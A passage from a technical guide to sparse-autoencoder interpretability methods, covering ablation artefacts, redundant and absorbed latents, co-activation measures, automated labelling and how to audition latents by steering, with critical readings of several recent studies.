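$$100\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 100\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (120,\ 0)$$

The second entries cancel. Ablating the first latent leaves $(60, -80)$, so the model receives a large value on the second axis where it should receive zero. The resulting damage comes from breaking the cancellation, so it is not evidence that the latent represents a concept. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lies outside the principal component. This reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average increase in loss from full ablation.

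The simplest correction is to leave such latents out of the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent whose decoder direction $d_j$ had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with the principal component $v_1$:

$$\cos^2(d_j, v_1) \ge 0.01$$

The correction removed between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent of the live latents. On GPT-2, the mean increase in loss for the top 50 was 0.0966 before the correction and 0.0130 after it. The mean fell because the list of latents changed; the original latents' effects haven't shrunk. More than 77 per cent of the new top 50 had counterparts in other SAEs.

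The corrected ranking was also somewhat more useful for control. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 latents and tried to switch the model between "is" and "are" by copying in those latents' activations from a sentence with a different subject. The success rate rose from 0 to 9 per cent on GPT-2, 32 per cent on Pythia-1.4B and 4 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B. Most attempts still failed, so the correction removes one kind of false positive but does not ensure that the remaining latents control a particular behaviour.

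The problem depends on the model and the SAE. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the principal component accounts for 70 and 78 per cent of the variance, 92 and 87 per cent of the top 50 had counterparts without any correction. The problem was also absent in every model when the SAE had an L1 penalty on its activations, since building the component from partly aligned latents needs larger activations. Leaving out the first token reduces the component's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing a latent's activations, only where it fires, with random draws from its own nonzero values worked well on GPT-2 and poorly on Pythia-1.4B. The principal component's share is therefore worth computing before the screen. If it is high, the random controls should also match the shortlisted latents on alignment with the component.

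Delisle and Tan measured the loss on ordinary text, which responds to any kind of damage. A logit difference between two plausible answers should be less affected, because general damage tends to lower both logits, but it can also move them closer together.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often treat ablation as a test of whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, and steering as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two can give opposite answers for a simple reason. Suppose two latents are either both 1 or both 0, and compare a behaviour that needs only one of them with a behaviour that needs both:

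| Behaviour | Remove one latent when both are active | Activate one latent when both are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Either latent is enough, $\min(1, f_1+f_2)$ | No change | Behaviour appears |
| Both are needed, $f_1 \times f_2$ | Behaviour disappears | No change |

Ablation finds latents that have no substitute, and steering finds latents that can work alone. Neither test can replace the other.

Steering has a further problem, because the experimenter can push a latent far beyond any value it takes on real text. Che and Li separate the two issues by using only natural values. They pair an input $c_1$ that shows the behaviour with a similar input $c_0$ that doesn't, and record the latent's values $z_1$ and $z_0$ on them. With $Y(c, z)$ as the average behaviour on input $c$ when the latent has value $z$, they compute

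$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, z_1) - Y(c_0, z_0)}{Y(c_1, z_1) - Y(c_0, z_0)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(c_1, z_1) - Y(c_1, z_0)}{Y(c_1, z_1) - Y(c_0, z_0)}$$

The first measures sufficiency, which is the share of the natural difference that appears when the latent takes its value from the other input. The second measures necessity, which is the share that disappears when the latent loses its usual value. Removal is a form of ablation that replaces the latent's value with one from a matched input instead of with zero or an average.

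They applied this to a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on names the model doesn't know. Strong steering with the latent raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent. Setting it to a high but natural value at the name's last token raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant. Setting it beyond its natural range at the same token raised the share by 12 points. The latent can therefore control whether the model declines to answer, but its ordinary values seem to contribute little.

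The full comparison also includes a companion latent for known names, a set of latents for subject-verb agreement, and directions computed as the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names:

| Representation | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| 147 latents for subject-verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
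| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The agreement latents pass both tests, which shows that natural values can produce a behaviour with the right set of latents. The Llama direction is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary at the token tested, so an ablation screen would have rejected it. Che and Li suggest that later layers may compensate for its removal. The results for the two single latents are less precise because they rest on 148 pairs with a natural difference of 41 answers. A value of 0.12 therefore amounts to five answers, and none of the four effects differed significantly from zero.

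A separate experiment gives stronger evidence about the known-name latent. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when a question used something's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, so the relevant information was at that place in the model. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so this latent did not carry that information.

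Che and Li's third test, downstream rescue, can find contributions that removal misses. They disrupt the behaviour by editing an earlier layer, then restore the latents to their natural values later in the network and measure how much of the behaviour returns. If several latents carry the same information, removing one has no effect, but restoring one after all of them have been disrupted can bring the behaviour back. Restoring the agreement latents reversed 88 per cent of the disruption. Restoring the Llama direction reversed 26 per cent, which is higher than its removal effect but still low.

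Explaining what the model did requires removing the latent or restoring it at its natural values, because strong steering may work through computations that the latent does not normally affect. Steering is the more direct test for control, and OpenAI preferred it in its study of emergent misalignment because ablating single latents rarely changed the behaviour. Researchers who want to control a model should therefore use ablation to decide which latents to steer with first, not to discard the rest.

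## Finding redundant latents by co-activation

A shortlist often contains redundant latents because the earlier stages score each latent separately. Two latents that fire on the same tokens and change the output in the same way get nearly the same scores, so they tend to pass or fail together. Auditioning both repeats work, and counting both overstates the number of distinct findings.

When several latents are similar, a researcher can keep just one if the others add nothing. The researcher can also merge them into a single unit whose contribution is the sum of theirs, or keep them all and ablate, steer and interpret them as a group. The right choice depends on why the latents fire together.

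The comparison should cover the whole shortlist that entered the ablation stage, because latents that can replace each other may all have failed that stage when ablated one at a time. It also requires the first stage to save activations for each token, not just one pooled number per text.

### Measures of similarity

Suppose that in a sample of $N$ tokens, latent A fires on $n_A$, latent B on $n_B$, and both on $n_{AB}$. Three measures compare when the latents fire:

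$$J = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A+n_B-n_{AB}}, \qquad \phi = \frac{N n_{AB} - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A n_B (N-n_A)(N-n_B)}}, \qquad P(B \mid A) = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A}$$

The Jaccard overlap $J$ of latents A and B is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two binary variables, whether A fires and whether B fires, so it is zero if the latents fire independently. The conditional firing probability $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that B fires when A does, and it usually differs from $P(A \mid B)$.

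Decoder cosine similarity compares the vectors that the latents add to the residual stream, and needs no text:

$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{\lVert d_A\rVert\,\lVert d_B\rVert}$$

As an example, take 10,000 tokens on which A fires 100 times, B 120 times and both together 80 times. Independent latents would coincide on only about 1.2 tokens. The Jaccard overlap is $80/140 = 0.57$, and

$$\phi = \frac{800{,}000 - 12{,}000}{\sqrt{100\times120\times9{,}900\times9{,}880}} \approx 0.73$$

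The table compares this case with three others.

| Firings in 10,000 tokens | Jaccard | Phi | $P(B \mid A)$ | $P(A \mid B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100, B 120, both 80 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| A 50, B 500, both 50 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| A 5,000, B 5,000, both 2,500 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 100, B 120, both 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, A never fires without B, but the Jaccard overlap is low because B also fires on many other tokens. Only the conditional probabilities show that A's tokens are a subset of B's. In the third row, two dense latents have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 by chance. Phi corrects for chance overlap, so a shortlist with dense latents needs phi as well as Jaccard.

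All three firing measures are unreliable for rare latents. A contrast set of 400 texts with 64 tokens each has 25,600 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared the firing patterns of two latents only if each had fired at least 20 times. When either latent falls below a minimum like this, recording the overlap as unknown is better than recording it as zero.

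### Why latents fire together

High co-activation has at least four causes, which call for different treatment.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Both conditional probabilities are high and the decoder directions are similar | Keep one, or merge |
| Hierarchy, such as "dog" and "animal" | One conditional probability is near 1 and the other is low | Keep the level of detail that the project needs |
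| Parts of one concept | The latents overlap, but their combination carries information that neither carries alone | Treat as a group |
| Shared topic | The latents fire in the same texts but seldom on the same token | Keep separate |

Counting co-activation by text instead of by token makes latents that share a topic look like duplicates. A latent for "referee" and one for "penalty" would fire in many of the same football reports, though almost never on the same word. A shared topic can also make latents overlap on single tokens if the contrast set is narrow. For example, if every flattering answer in the set is about medicine, a latent for praise and a latent for medical advice may fire on the same sentences. Recomputing the overlap on texts about other subjects would separate them.

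Duplicate latents are hard to distinguish from latents that each represent part of one concept. Similar decoder directions suggest duplication, but two latents with similar directions can still differ in when they fire, and the project may need that information.

### Clusters and thresholds

Pairs are enough for a short list, but larger sets need clustering. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this for whole dictionaries on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B:

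1. They recorded which latents fired on each token, in a sample of about two million tokens for GPT-2 Small. There they ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise.
2. They computed the Jaccard overlap for every pair. Raw counts would have favoured the few latents that fire on a very large number of tokens.
3. They drew a graph with latents as points and overlaps as links, and removed the weak links. A binary search found the threshold at which the largest connected cluster had at most 200 latents.
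4. They plotted the activations of each cluster's latents on texts that activated them, to find out whether the latents made more sense together.

On Gemma-2-2B, the search at first gave a very high threshold because many latents fired together on the start-of-text token. Clarke and colleagues therefore excluded special tokens, which is sensible for any co-activation count.

Their threshold keeps the clusters to a manageable size, but it doesn't define how similar two latents must be to count as duplicates. Zhang and Wang use a stricter rule. They call a pair duplicate-like if both conditional probabilities are at least 0.8, which implies a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.67. The pair in the worked example fails because A fires on only 67 per cent of B's tokens. A looser threshold is better for ablation, since an unnecessary group adds only a few extra runs.

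Connected clusters can also contain latents that never fire together. Suppose A fires on tokens 1 to 100, B on tokens 51 to 150 and C on tokens 101 to 200. The overlap is 0.33 between A and B and between B and C, so a threshold of 0.3 puts all three in one cluster, even though A and C share no tokens. Requiring every pair in a cluster to pass the threshold prevents this.

### Clusters that carry information jointly

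Keeping only one latent per cluster would lose information in some of the study's clusters. One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent, the hub, fires in every such phrase, and others respond to "one of", "some of" or "all of". The relative strength of these other latents distinguishes intermediate amounts. The "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent in "many of", and weaker in "almost all of". Keeping only the hub would show that the text mentions an amount, but not how large it is.

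A cluster in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that, examined alone, looks like a second latent for Tuesday. Clarke and colleagues plotted the cluster and found that the eighth latent fires alongside any day's latent when the token has no space before it. The strength of the day's own latent did not distinguish tokens with a preceding space from those without one. Someone who judged the latents one by one would probably have discarded the eighth as a duplicate.

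Ambiguous text also causes latents to co-activate. In another GPT-2 cluster, the latents distinguish uses of "how", such as questions ("How did you guys meet?") and degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Several of them fire at once on a phrase like "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. These latents represent competing readings, so a researcher interested in one reading should keep them separate.

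These examples don't show how common such clusters are, because Clarke and colleagues looked through Gemma clusters of five to seven latents for cases they could interpret, and they describe their wider search as non-exhaustive. They also found that most latents could be interpreted on their own, and that clusters became smaller and less common in wider SAEs. But the Gemma dictionaries they used had about 16,000 latents, a common size, so these clusters aren't confined to tiny SAEs.

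### Ablating or steering a whole cluster

Plots of activations show that a combination of latents carries information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the experimenter removes the contributions of all the latents in a cluster $C$ at once:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j\in C} f_j(x)\,d_j$$

If $E_C$ is the effect of this edit and $E_j$ the effect of ablating latent $j$ alone, the difference

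$$I_C = E_C - \sum_{j \in C} E_j$$

shows whether the latents interact. It is zero if their effects simply add up. It is large for latents that can replace each other, and such a group belongs on the list although none of its members passed alone. Ten clusters on 200 prompts take 2,000 forward passes, or 40 seconds at 50 passes a second. Putting the latents back one at a time then shows which of them are enough to restore the behaviour.

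The random controls must also be groups, and they should match the cluster in number of latents, firing rate and the size of the vector removed at each token. Three latents in a cluster tend to fire on the same tokens, so ablating them removes three contributions at once, whereas ablating three random latents usually removes one at a time. Without the last match, the cluster will look important if larger edits do disproportionate damage, even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour.

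For steering, a natural choice is a weighted sum of the directions, rescaled to length one:

$$d_C = \frac{\sum_{j\in C} \bar f_j\,d_j}{\big\lVert \sum_{j\in C} \bar f_j\,d_j \big\rVert}$$

where $\bar f_j$ is the latent's average activation on texts with the behaviour. Without the rescaling, two directions of length one with a cosine of 0.7 add up to a vector of length 1.84, so the group would seem to steer better than a single latent just because the push is bigger. The weights matter too. In the "of" cluster, one set of weights corresponds to "many of" and another to "almost all of", so a single fixed direction can't reproduce everything the cluster represents.

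### Latents for one concept that never fire together

Clarke and colleagues also found a cluster in Gemma's first layer that fires on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". The dictionary has a latent that fires most strongly on "one", and its direction was closer than any other latent's to that of a probe trained to recognise number words. This latent was missing from the cluster because it rarely fires together with the other number latents. Clarke and colleagues suspect feature absorption.

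Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this problem with a spelling task whose answers are easy to check. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They then measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

Some letters were split across latents. In one SAE, one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with an uppercase "L". No token begins with both, so their overlap is zero in any amount of text. Chanin and colleagues detect such splits with a probe limited to the best latent, then the best two, and so on. For "L", the probe improved sharply with a second latent. This method works well but requires labelled examples of the concept.

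Absorption is harder to spot because the general latent looks complete. In layer 3, one latent seemed to represent words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of "S" words it catches with the share of its firings that are correct). But it didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction before ablating it, so the "short" latent was supplying the information about the first letter.

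The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular unit directions $s$ and $h$, and both have strength 1 on the word "short". Two separate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with the direction $(s+h)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the word equally well with an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four features. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with another, the SAE learned a general latent that was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

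They report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found that changing the width or sparsity did not solve it. A co-activation check will therefore routinely miss latents that a group ablation should include.

Decoder similarity doesn't reliably find the related latents that co-activation misses. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "S" words, about a fifth of the main latent's value, but its activation was about five times as strong, which compensated for the low cosine. If the probe's direction is all the two latents have in common, the cosine between them is about 0.07, far too low to stand out, compared with 0.71 in the simplified example above.

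### Comparing downstream effects

Another way to match latents that never fire together is to compare what happens to the output when each one is ablated. For latent $j$, average the change in all the logits over the prompts on which it fires, and then compare two latents by the cosine between these averages:

$$e_j = \operatorname{mean}_{x:\,f_j(x)>0}\big[\ell(x - f_j(x)\,d_j) - \ell(x)\big], \qquad s_{ij} = \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

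The ablation stage already computes these logits, so comparing them only requires storing them. In the spelling task, ablating the "short" latent on "short" and ablating the "starts with S" latent on other "S" words should both make the letter "S" less likely. The "short" latent probably affects other words too, so it helps to compare only the logits that matter for the behaviour, in this case those for the 26 letters.

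Similar effects don't prove absorption, however. Latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would fire on different tokens and might promote the same political vocabulary, even if neither had taken over any of the other's function. Measuring effects on a later SAE's latents instead of on the logits has an additional weakness, because that SAE may have absorbed the same concept.

Zhang and Wang compared the downstream effects of one pair of latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but 7 times together, a Jaccard overlap of 0.02. Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction, scaled to the same length, to the residual stream on 18 prompts where neither latent was active, such as "The committee's primary". The logit of "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 with one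 direction and 0.61 with the other. Across the prompts, the two lists of changes had a cosine of 0.94.

That cosine overstates the agreement, because two lists of mostly positive numbers have a high cosine even when they are unrelated. Zhang and Wang also chose "aim" after an exploratory search. The comparison with other latents is more convincing, because the pair raised the logit by 0.47 more than control latents that fired about as often but had dissimilar directions (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.60). So two latents with almost no overlap can have similar effects on the output, at least on one token.

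### How often similar directions mean duplication

Zhang and Wang also measured redundancy in more than 600 SAEs. They call two latents redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, a fairly loose criterion that allows angles up to about 46 degrees. They then ranked the latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token.

In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In ordinary L1 SAEs, 26 per cent of the ten most dominant latents had a redundant partner in the most dominant quarter. Rankings that favour strong or frequent activation may therefore produce shortlists with a higher proportion of duplicates than the dictionary as a whole.

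Dead latents, which never fired in the sample, can distort such counts. They appeared in between less than 1 and 52 per cent of redundant pairs, depending on the type of SAE. In JumpReLU SAEs, the least dominant quarter at first seemed to contain the most redundant pairs. After Zhang and Wang excluded pairs with dead latents from that quarter, the most dominant quarter had the largest share. Excluding pairs from only one quarter makes that result more likely, but the figure of 1.64 comes from an analysis that treated all quarters alike.

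Their explanation, that dead latents keep directions close to their random starting values and so match by accident, is incomplete. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, the cosine between two independent random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so values of 0.7 essentially never occur by chance. Either training must have aligned these latents, or some of them are not dead. The sample had only about 12,000 tokens, and a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would have an 89 per cent chance of never firing in it. A project that excludes dead latents should identify them on a much larger corpus.

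Zhang and Wang took a set of latent pairs in which each latent fired at least 20 times, and compared the tokens on which the two latents fired. Their controls were pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3.

| Firing pattern | Cosine at least 0.7 | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-like: both conditional probabilities at least 0.8 | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Nested: one at least 0.8, the other at most 0.6 | 15.3% | 1.2% |
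| Largely separate: Jaccard at most 0.1, both conditional probabilities at most 0.2 | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Fewer than a third of the pairs with similar directions were duplicates by this standard. Merging every pair above 0.7 would combine many latents that fire on different tokens. A co-activation check alone would miss the fifth of pairs that almost never fire on the same tokens. One such pair has a latent for "they" and another for "he" and "she", with a decoder cosine of 0.76 and no shared tokens in a fresh sample. Whether to merge those two depends on whether the project needs to distinguish grammatical number.

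Zhang and Wang argue that the sparsity penalty already discourages latents with the same firing pattern, because one latent could replace both. The 30 per cent of pairs that look like duplicates suggests that the penalty is often too weak, or that the ratio between the two latents' activations varies, so a single latent couldn't replace them exactly.

### Close neighbours and steering strength

A latent with close neighbours may be easier to steer with, so someone who wants to control the model should consider this before deleting it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues tested this for refusals in *Look Before You Steer* (2026). They ranked latents by how much more often each fired on harmful requests than on neutral text and kept the top 300. They then dropped latents that hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities when amplified, which left 75 to 300, depending on the model and layer.

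The number of latents that passed the second filter varied widely. All 300 passed on Llama-3.1-8B, 113 on Qwen3-8B, and 75 in one layer of Gemma-2 9B. The other five Gemma conditions each ended with exactly 100, which suggests the number was also capped. These counts are therefore a poor guide to the share of latents such a filter will keep.

For each remaining latent, Khan and colleagues steered at eight strengths on 100 prompts and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They compared that strength with the cosine between the latent's decoder vector and the nearest other latent's, and with the average cosine for the 50 nearest.

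Latents with closer neighbours generally needed less steering. In the four Gemma conditions with few failures, the rank correlation between the 50-neighbour average and the required strength was between −0.29 and −0.55 among latents that reached the target. On Llama, the correlations for the two measures were weaker, between −0.16 and −0.27. Geometry helped rank the latents but explained almost none of the variation in the required strength itself. It also failed in the deepest layer of Gemma-2 2B, where strong steering made the text incoherent.

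On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, geometry was unrelated to the required strength among the 98 latents that reached the target. Including the 15 that never reached it produced a positive correlation of about 0.28, so latents with close neighbours were more likely to fail. Khan and colleagues describe this as geometry predicting whether a latent can steer at all, but the relationship is in the opposite direction from the one on Gemma.

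Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with one latent also activates its neighbours, which then contribute to refusal. But later layers receive only the edited vector, so the neighbours add nothing beyond the steering direction. A simpler explanation is that some latents point more directly towards refusal, and that an SAE has many latents in that region. The neighbours of easily steered latents were indeed 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected latents. Under either explanation, a redundancy filter may delete the latent that needs the least steering strength. That latent isn't necessarily the best choice, though, because Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects.

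They also tested co-activation as a predictor, using the average correlation between a latent's activations and those of its most co-active partners on 99 prompts. In the Gemma-2 9B condition with 75 latents, 59 never fired on those prompts, so their scores were automatically zero. Across all 75, the score seemed to predict the required strength, with a correlation of 0.33, but the relationship was no longer significant among the 16 that fired. With only 16 latents, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

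The zeros are surprising because the prompts came from the pool that Khan and colleagues had used to select the latents. They ranked latents by how much more often each one fired on harmful requests, so a latent that never fires on those requests can't have a positive score. Either the top 300 included many latents with no positive difference, or the two steps measured activations differently. Counting each latent's firings before computing any correlation would have exposed the problem.

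## Auditioning the shortlist

Once the duplicates are gone, perhaps 30 latents remain. The audition establishes what each one does and whether the project can use it. A judge (a person or a language model) first reads texts on which the latent fires. The judge then reads what the model under study writes when the experimenter turns the latent up or down, and compares it with text from the unedited model. A project that will use the latents only as detectors, not to control the model, can skip the second step.

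### A protocol

1. Write the rubric before reading anything. It should define the target effect, what counts as broken text, and the score a latent needs to pass.
2. Mix in about ten random latents with similar density and activation size, and don't tell the judge which ones they are.
3. Hide each latent's published label and its earlier scores. The judge writes a description from half of the activating texts.
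4. Give a second judge only that description and ask which of the remaining texts activate the latent. Include near misses, which are similar texts on which the latent is silent.
5. Steer at two strengths in each direction on 20 prompts. Show each steered text next to an unsteered one in random order, and ask which shows the described effect.
6. Rate fluency and relevance to the prompt separately, and note any other changes.
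7. Have two people independently judge a sample, including some latents that the model judge rejected.

A judge who guesses at random will pick the steered text in at least 15 of 20 pairs about 2 per cent of the time. Testing 40 latents at four strengths each would produce about three such results by chance, so the best strength for each latent needs a second test on new prompts. A judge can also recognise steered text by its repetitions, so a pair with broken text should count as a failure.

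Most latents in the dictionary presumably do something, so a random latent may have a consistent effect. It should still fail the audition because that effect is not the one the project needs. If many random latents pass, the rubric is too vague.

### Texts from the whole activation range

A latent's highest-activating texts make it look more specific than it is. Suppose the top 20 are all about tax fraud, but the latent usually fires weakly, on almost anything about money. A judge who sees only those 20 texts will label it "tax fraud".

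Sampling from five equal bands of the activation range avoids this, as long as the final figure takes into account how common each band is. For example:

| Band | Share of firings | Texts that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.1% | 100% |
| Second | 0.4% | 100% |
| Third | 1.5% | 90% |
| Fourth | 8% | 70% |
| Lowest | 90% | 30% |

The share of firings that fit the label is 78 per cent as a plain average over the bands, but only 34 per cent over all firings. A detector with a high threshold could still use this latent, since the threshold would exclude the lowest band.

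The choice of corpus also matters. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) cite earlier work on an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron seemed to change meaning with the dataset used to examine it. Using texts from two unrelated corpora makes this easier to notice.

Near misses show the limits of what a latent responds to. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for latents that distinguish Gemma 3 4B's ordinary replies from its replies in an assigned role and from its stories. One latent in layer 9 looked like a latent for fiction but seems to depend largely on the user's request for a story. It fired in every sample where the user asked for a story, in at least 90 per cent of samples for each role, and in only 7.7 per cent of ordinary replies. When the user supplied the opening of a story without asking for one, it fired in only 20.5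 per cent of samples. A second latent fired in every sample of both kinds of story sample, so it seems to depend largely on the storytelling itself.

### Automated labelling

A person can read the activating texts for 30 latents but not for a whole dictionary, so most published labels come from language models. One model reads activating texts and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict the latent's activations on new texts. The description's score is either the correlation between predicted and real activations or, in simpler versions, the share of texts for which the model correctly predicts whether the latent fires. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) traces the method to a 2023 study of neurons by Bills and colleagues.

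This score depends on the negative texts. Suppose a latent fires only on penalty shoot-outs and its label is "sport". The label gets a perfect score on ten activating texts and ten random negative texts that don't mention sport. If five of the negative texts are about other sports, the score falls to 75 per cent.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, include near misses in the score. They built an agent, a language model that chooses its own tests, to describe a latent and revise the description. A model writes prompts $P$ that should activate the latent according to the description, and boundary prompts $B$ on related subjects that should not. With $\tau$ as the activation threshold,

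$$\text{Act} = \frac{\#\{x\in P: f(x)>\tau\}}{|P|}, \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{\#\{x\in B: f(x)\le\tau\}}{|B|}, \qquad S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\,\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act}+\text{Bnd}}$$

The harmonic mean penalises a description that does well on only one part. If 95 per cent of the first group activate the latent but only 40 per cent of the boundary prompts leave it inactive, the score is 0.56.

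On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, the agent scored 91.4 per cent, against 78.3 for an earlier agent called SAGE. Most of the gain came from the boundary prompts, where the score rose from 72.8 to 91.2 per cent. The agent could revise its description and have new test prompts written for up to ten rounds, using the same measures reported in the results. The reported scores are therefore probably higher than the descriptions would get on prompts that played no part in the revisions. In a full set of 250 latents, the first description met all of the study's criteria for 20 latents, and the final description did so for 200. Some of that improvement must be real, and a test on unused prompts would show how much.

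### Does the latent fire on similar texts?

A label can describe every text on which a latent fires and still be misleading, because the latent may be silent on many other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu call the share of similar texts that activate a latent its sensitivity. They measure it without using a label:

1. Collect 15 activating texts, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for higher activations. Each consists of the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
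2. Ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model and count how many activate the latent.

Leaving the label out of the prompt avoids mistaking a bad description for an insensitive latent. In early trials, adding automatically written labels produced fewer texts that activated the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

Of 10,000 latents sampled from a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2,061 were common enough to study and still fired reliably on the shortened texts. Of these, 1,347 had high automated interpretability scores. Among those 1,347, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

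Ten texts per latent give a noisy estimate. A latent that fires on 80 per cent of similar texts has a 3 per cent chance of scoring 0.5 or lower. If all 1,347 latents were like that, chance would produce about 44 such scores, so the 82 latents that scored this low probably include many that are reasonably sensitive. Chance would produce almost no scores of 0.2 or lower, so the 23 latents that scored that low are much better evidence of a real problem. For a shortlist, generating 50 texts per latent takes little compute and reduces the standard error from about 13 to 6 percentage points.

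Poorly generated texts are unlikely to explain most of the failures, though the evidence comes from small samples. Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with the latent's real examples. The judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79 per cent of the generated texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 texts that had activated the latent. They rated all 16 texts written for other latents as unrelated or only weakly related.

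Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. Feature absorption is one possible reason. Low sensitivity matters most for a detector, which will miss relevant texts, and less for steering, which doesn't depend on whether the latent fires.

### Choosing the steering strength

In the second half of the audition, a latent can fail just because the experimenter chose the wrong steering strength. Steering too weakly may change nothing, while steering too strongly may reduce the text to repetition. With Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues found that the average score on AxBench, the steering benchmark described earlier, declined beyond a steering factor of 2. Repeated tokens dominated the text at factors of 3 and above.

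The rule for choosing the strength can matter as much as the choice of latent. Liu and colleagues compared two rules on the same generated texts. The first picks the strength with the best judged score on separate instructions, and it averaged 0.140. The second, from Arad and colleagues, weighs how often the latent's top tokens appear against how unnatural the text is, and it averaged 0.105. The first rule had an advantage because it optimises the measure the benchmark reports.

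An AxBench score of zero might mean that the latent had no effect or that the text became incoherent. The experimenter should try a higher strength if the latent had no effect and a lower one if the text became incoherent. Recording the concept, instruction and fluency ratings separately helps distinguish the two cases.

### The persona study

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues auditioned hundreds of latents in a standard way. They wrote 12 prompts, of which four asked the assistant about itself, four assigned it a role and four asked for a story. For each latent they added its decoder direction at every token, at plus and minus twice the latent's highest activation in the dataset. They generated three texts per prompt in each direction, one at temperature 0 (always taking the most likely token) and two with random sampling:

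$$12 \text{ prompts} \times 2 \text{ directions} \times 3 \text{ texts} = 72 \text{ steered texts.}$$

Another 36 texts from the unsteered model, three per prompt, served as a baseline. A judge model, Qwen-3.7 Max, read all 108 texts and identified the most coherent change in behaviour. It described that change for each of the six combinations of prompt type and steering direction, and listed the texts that showed it.

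A latent passed if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 texts showed the effect. Each group has four prompts with three texts each, so an effect limited to three prompts can appear in only nine texts, and a group counts only if the effect appears on every prompt. Danilov and colleagues then read the judge's output for all the latents that passed and labelled them by hand.

Steering in both directions revealed effects that amplification alone would have missed. For example, suppressing 11 of the 92 latents that make the text more literary also brought out the assistant, which began commenting on the story or speaking through the characters. Four other latents, when amplified, made the assistant interrupt a role. Steering may merely have disrupted the prompt that assigned the role, so Danilov and colleagues repeated the test in conversations where the model was already playing its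 part. Three of the four still made the assistant interrupt.

They preferred steering to ablation because other latents can carry the same information and the model may read that information at several tokens. In a preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. But the steering strengths lie outside the latents' natural range, so the results don't show what a latent normally contributes. They also used only one strength in each direction, to keep the judging manageable, and would have missed any latent that needed a different strength.

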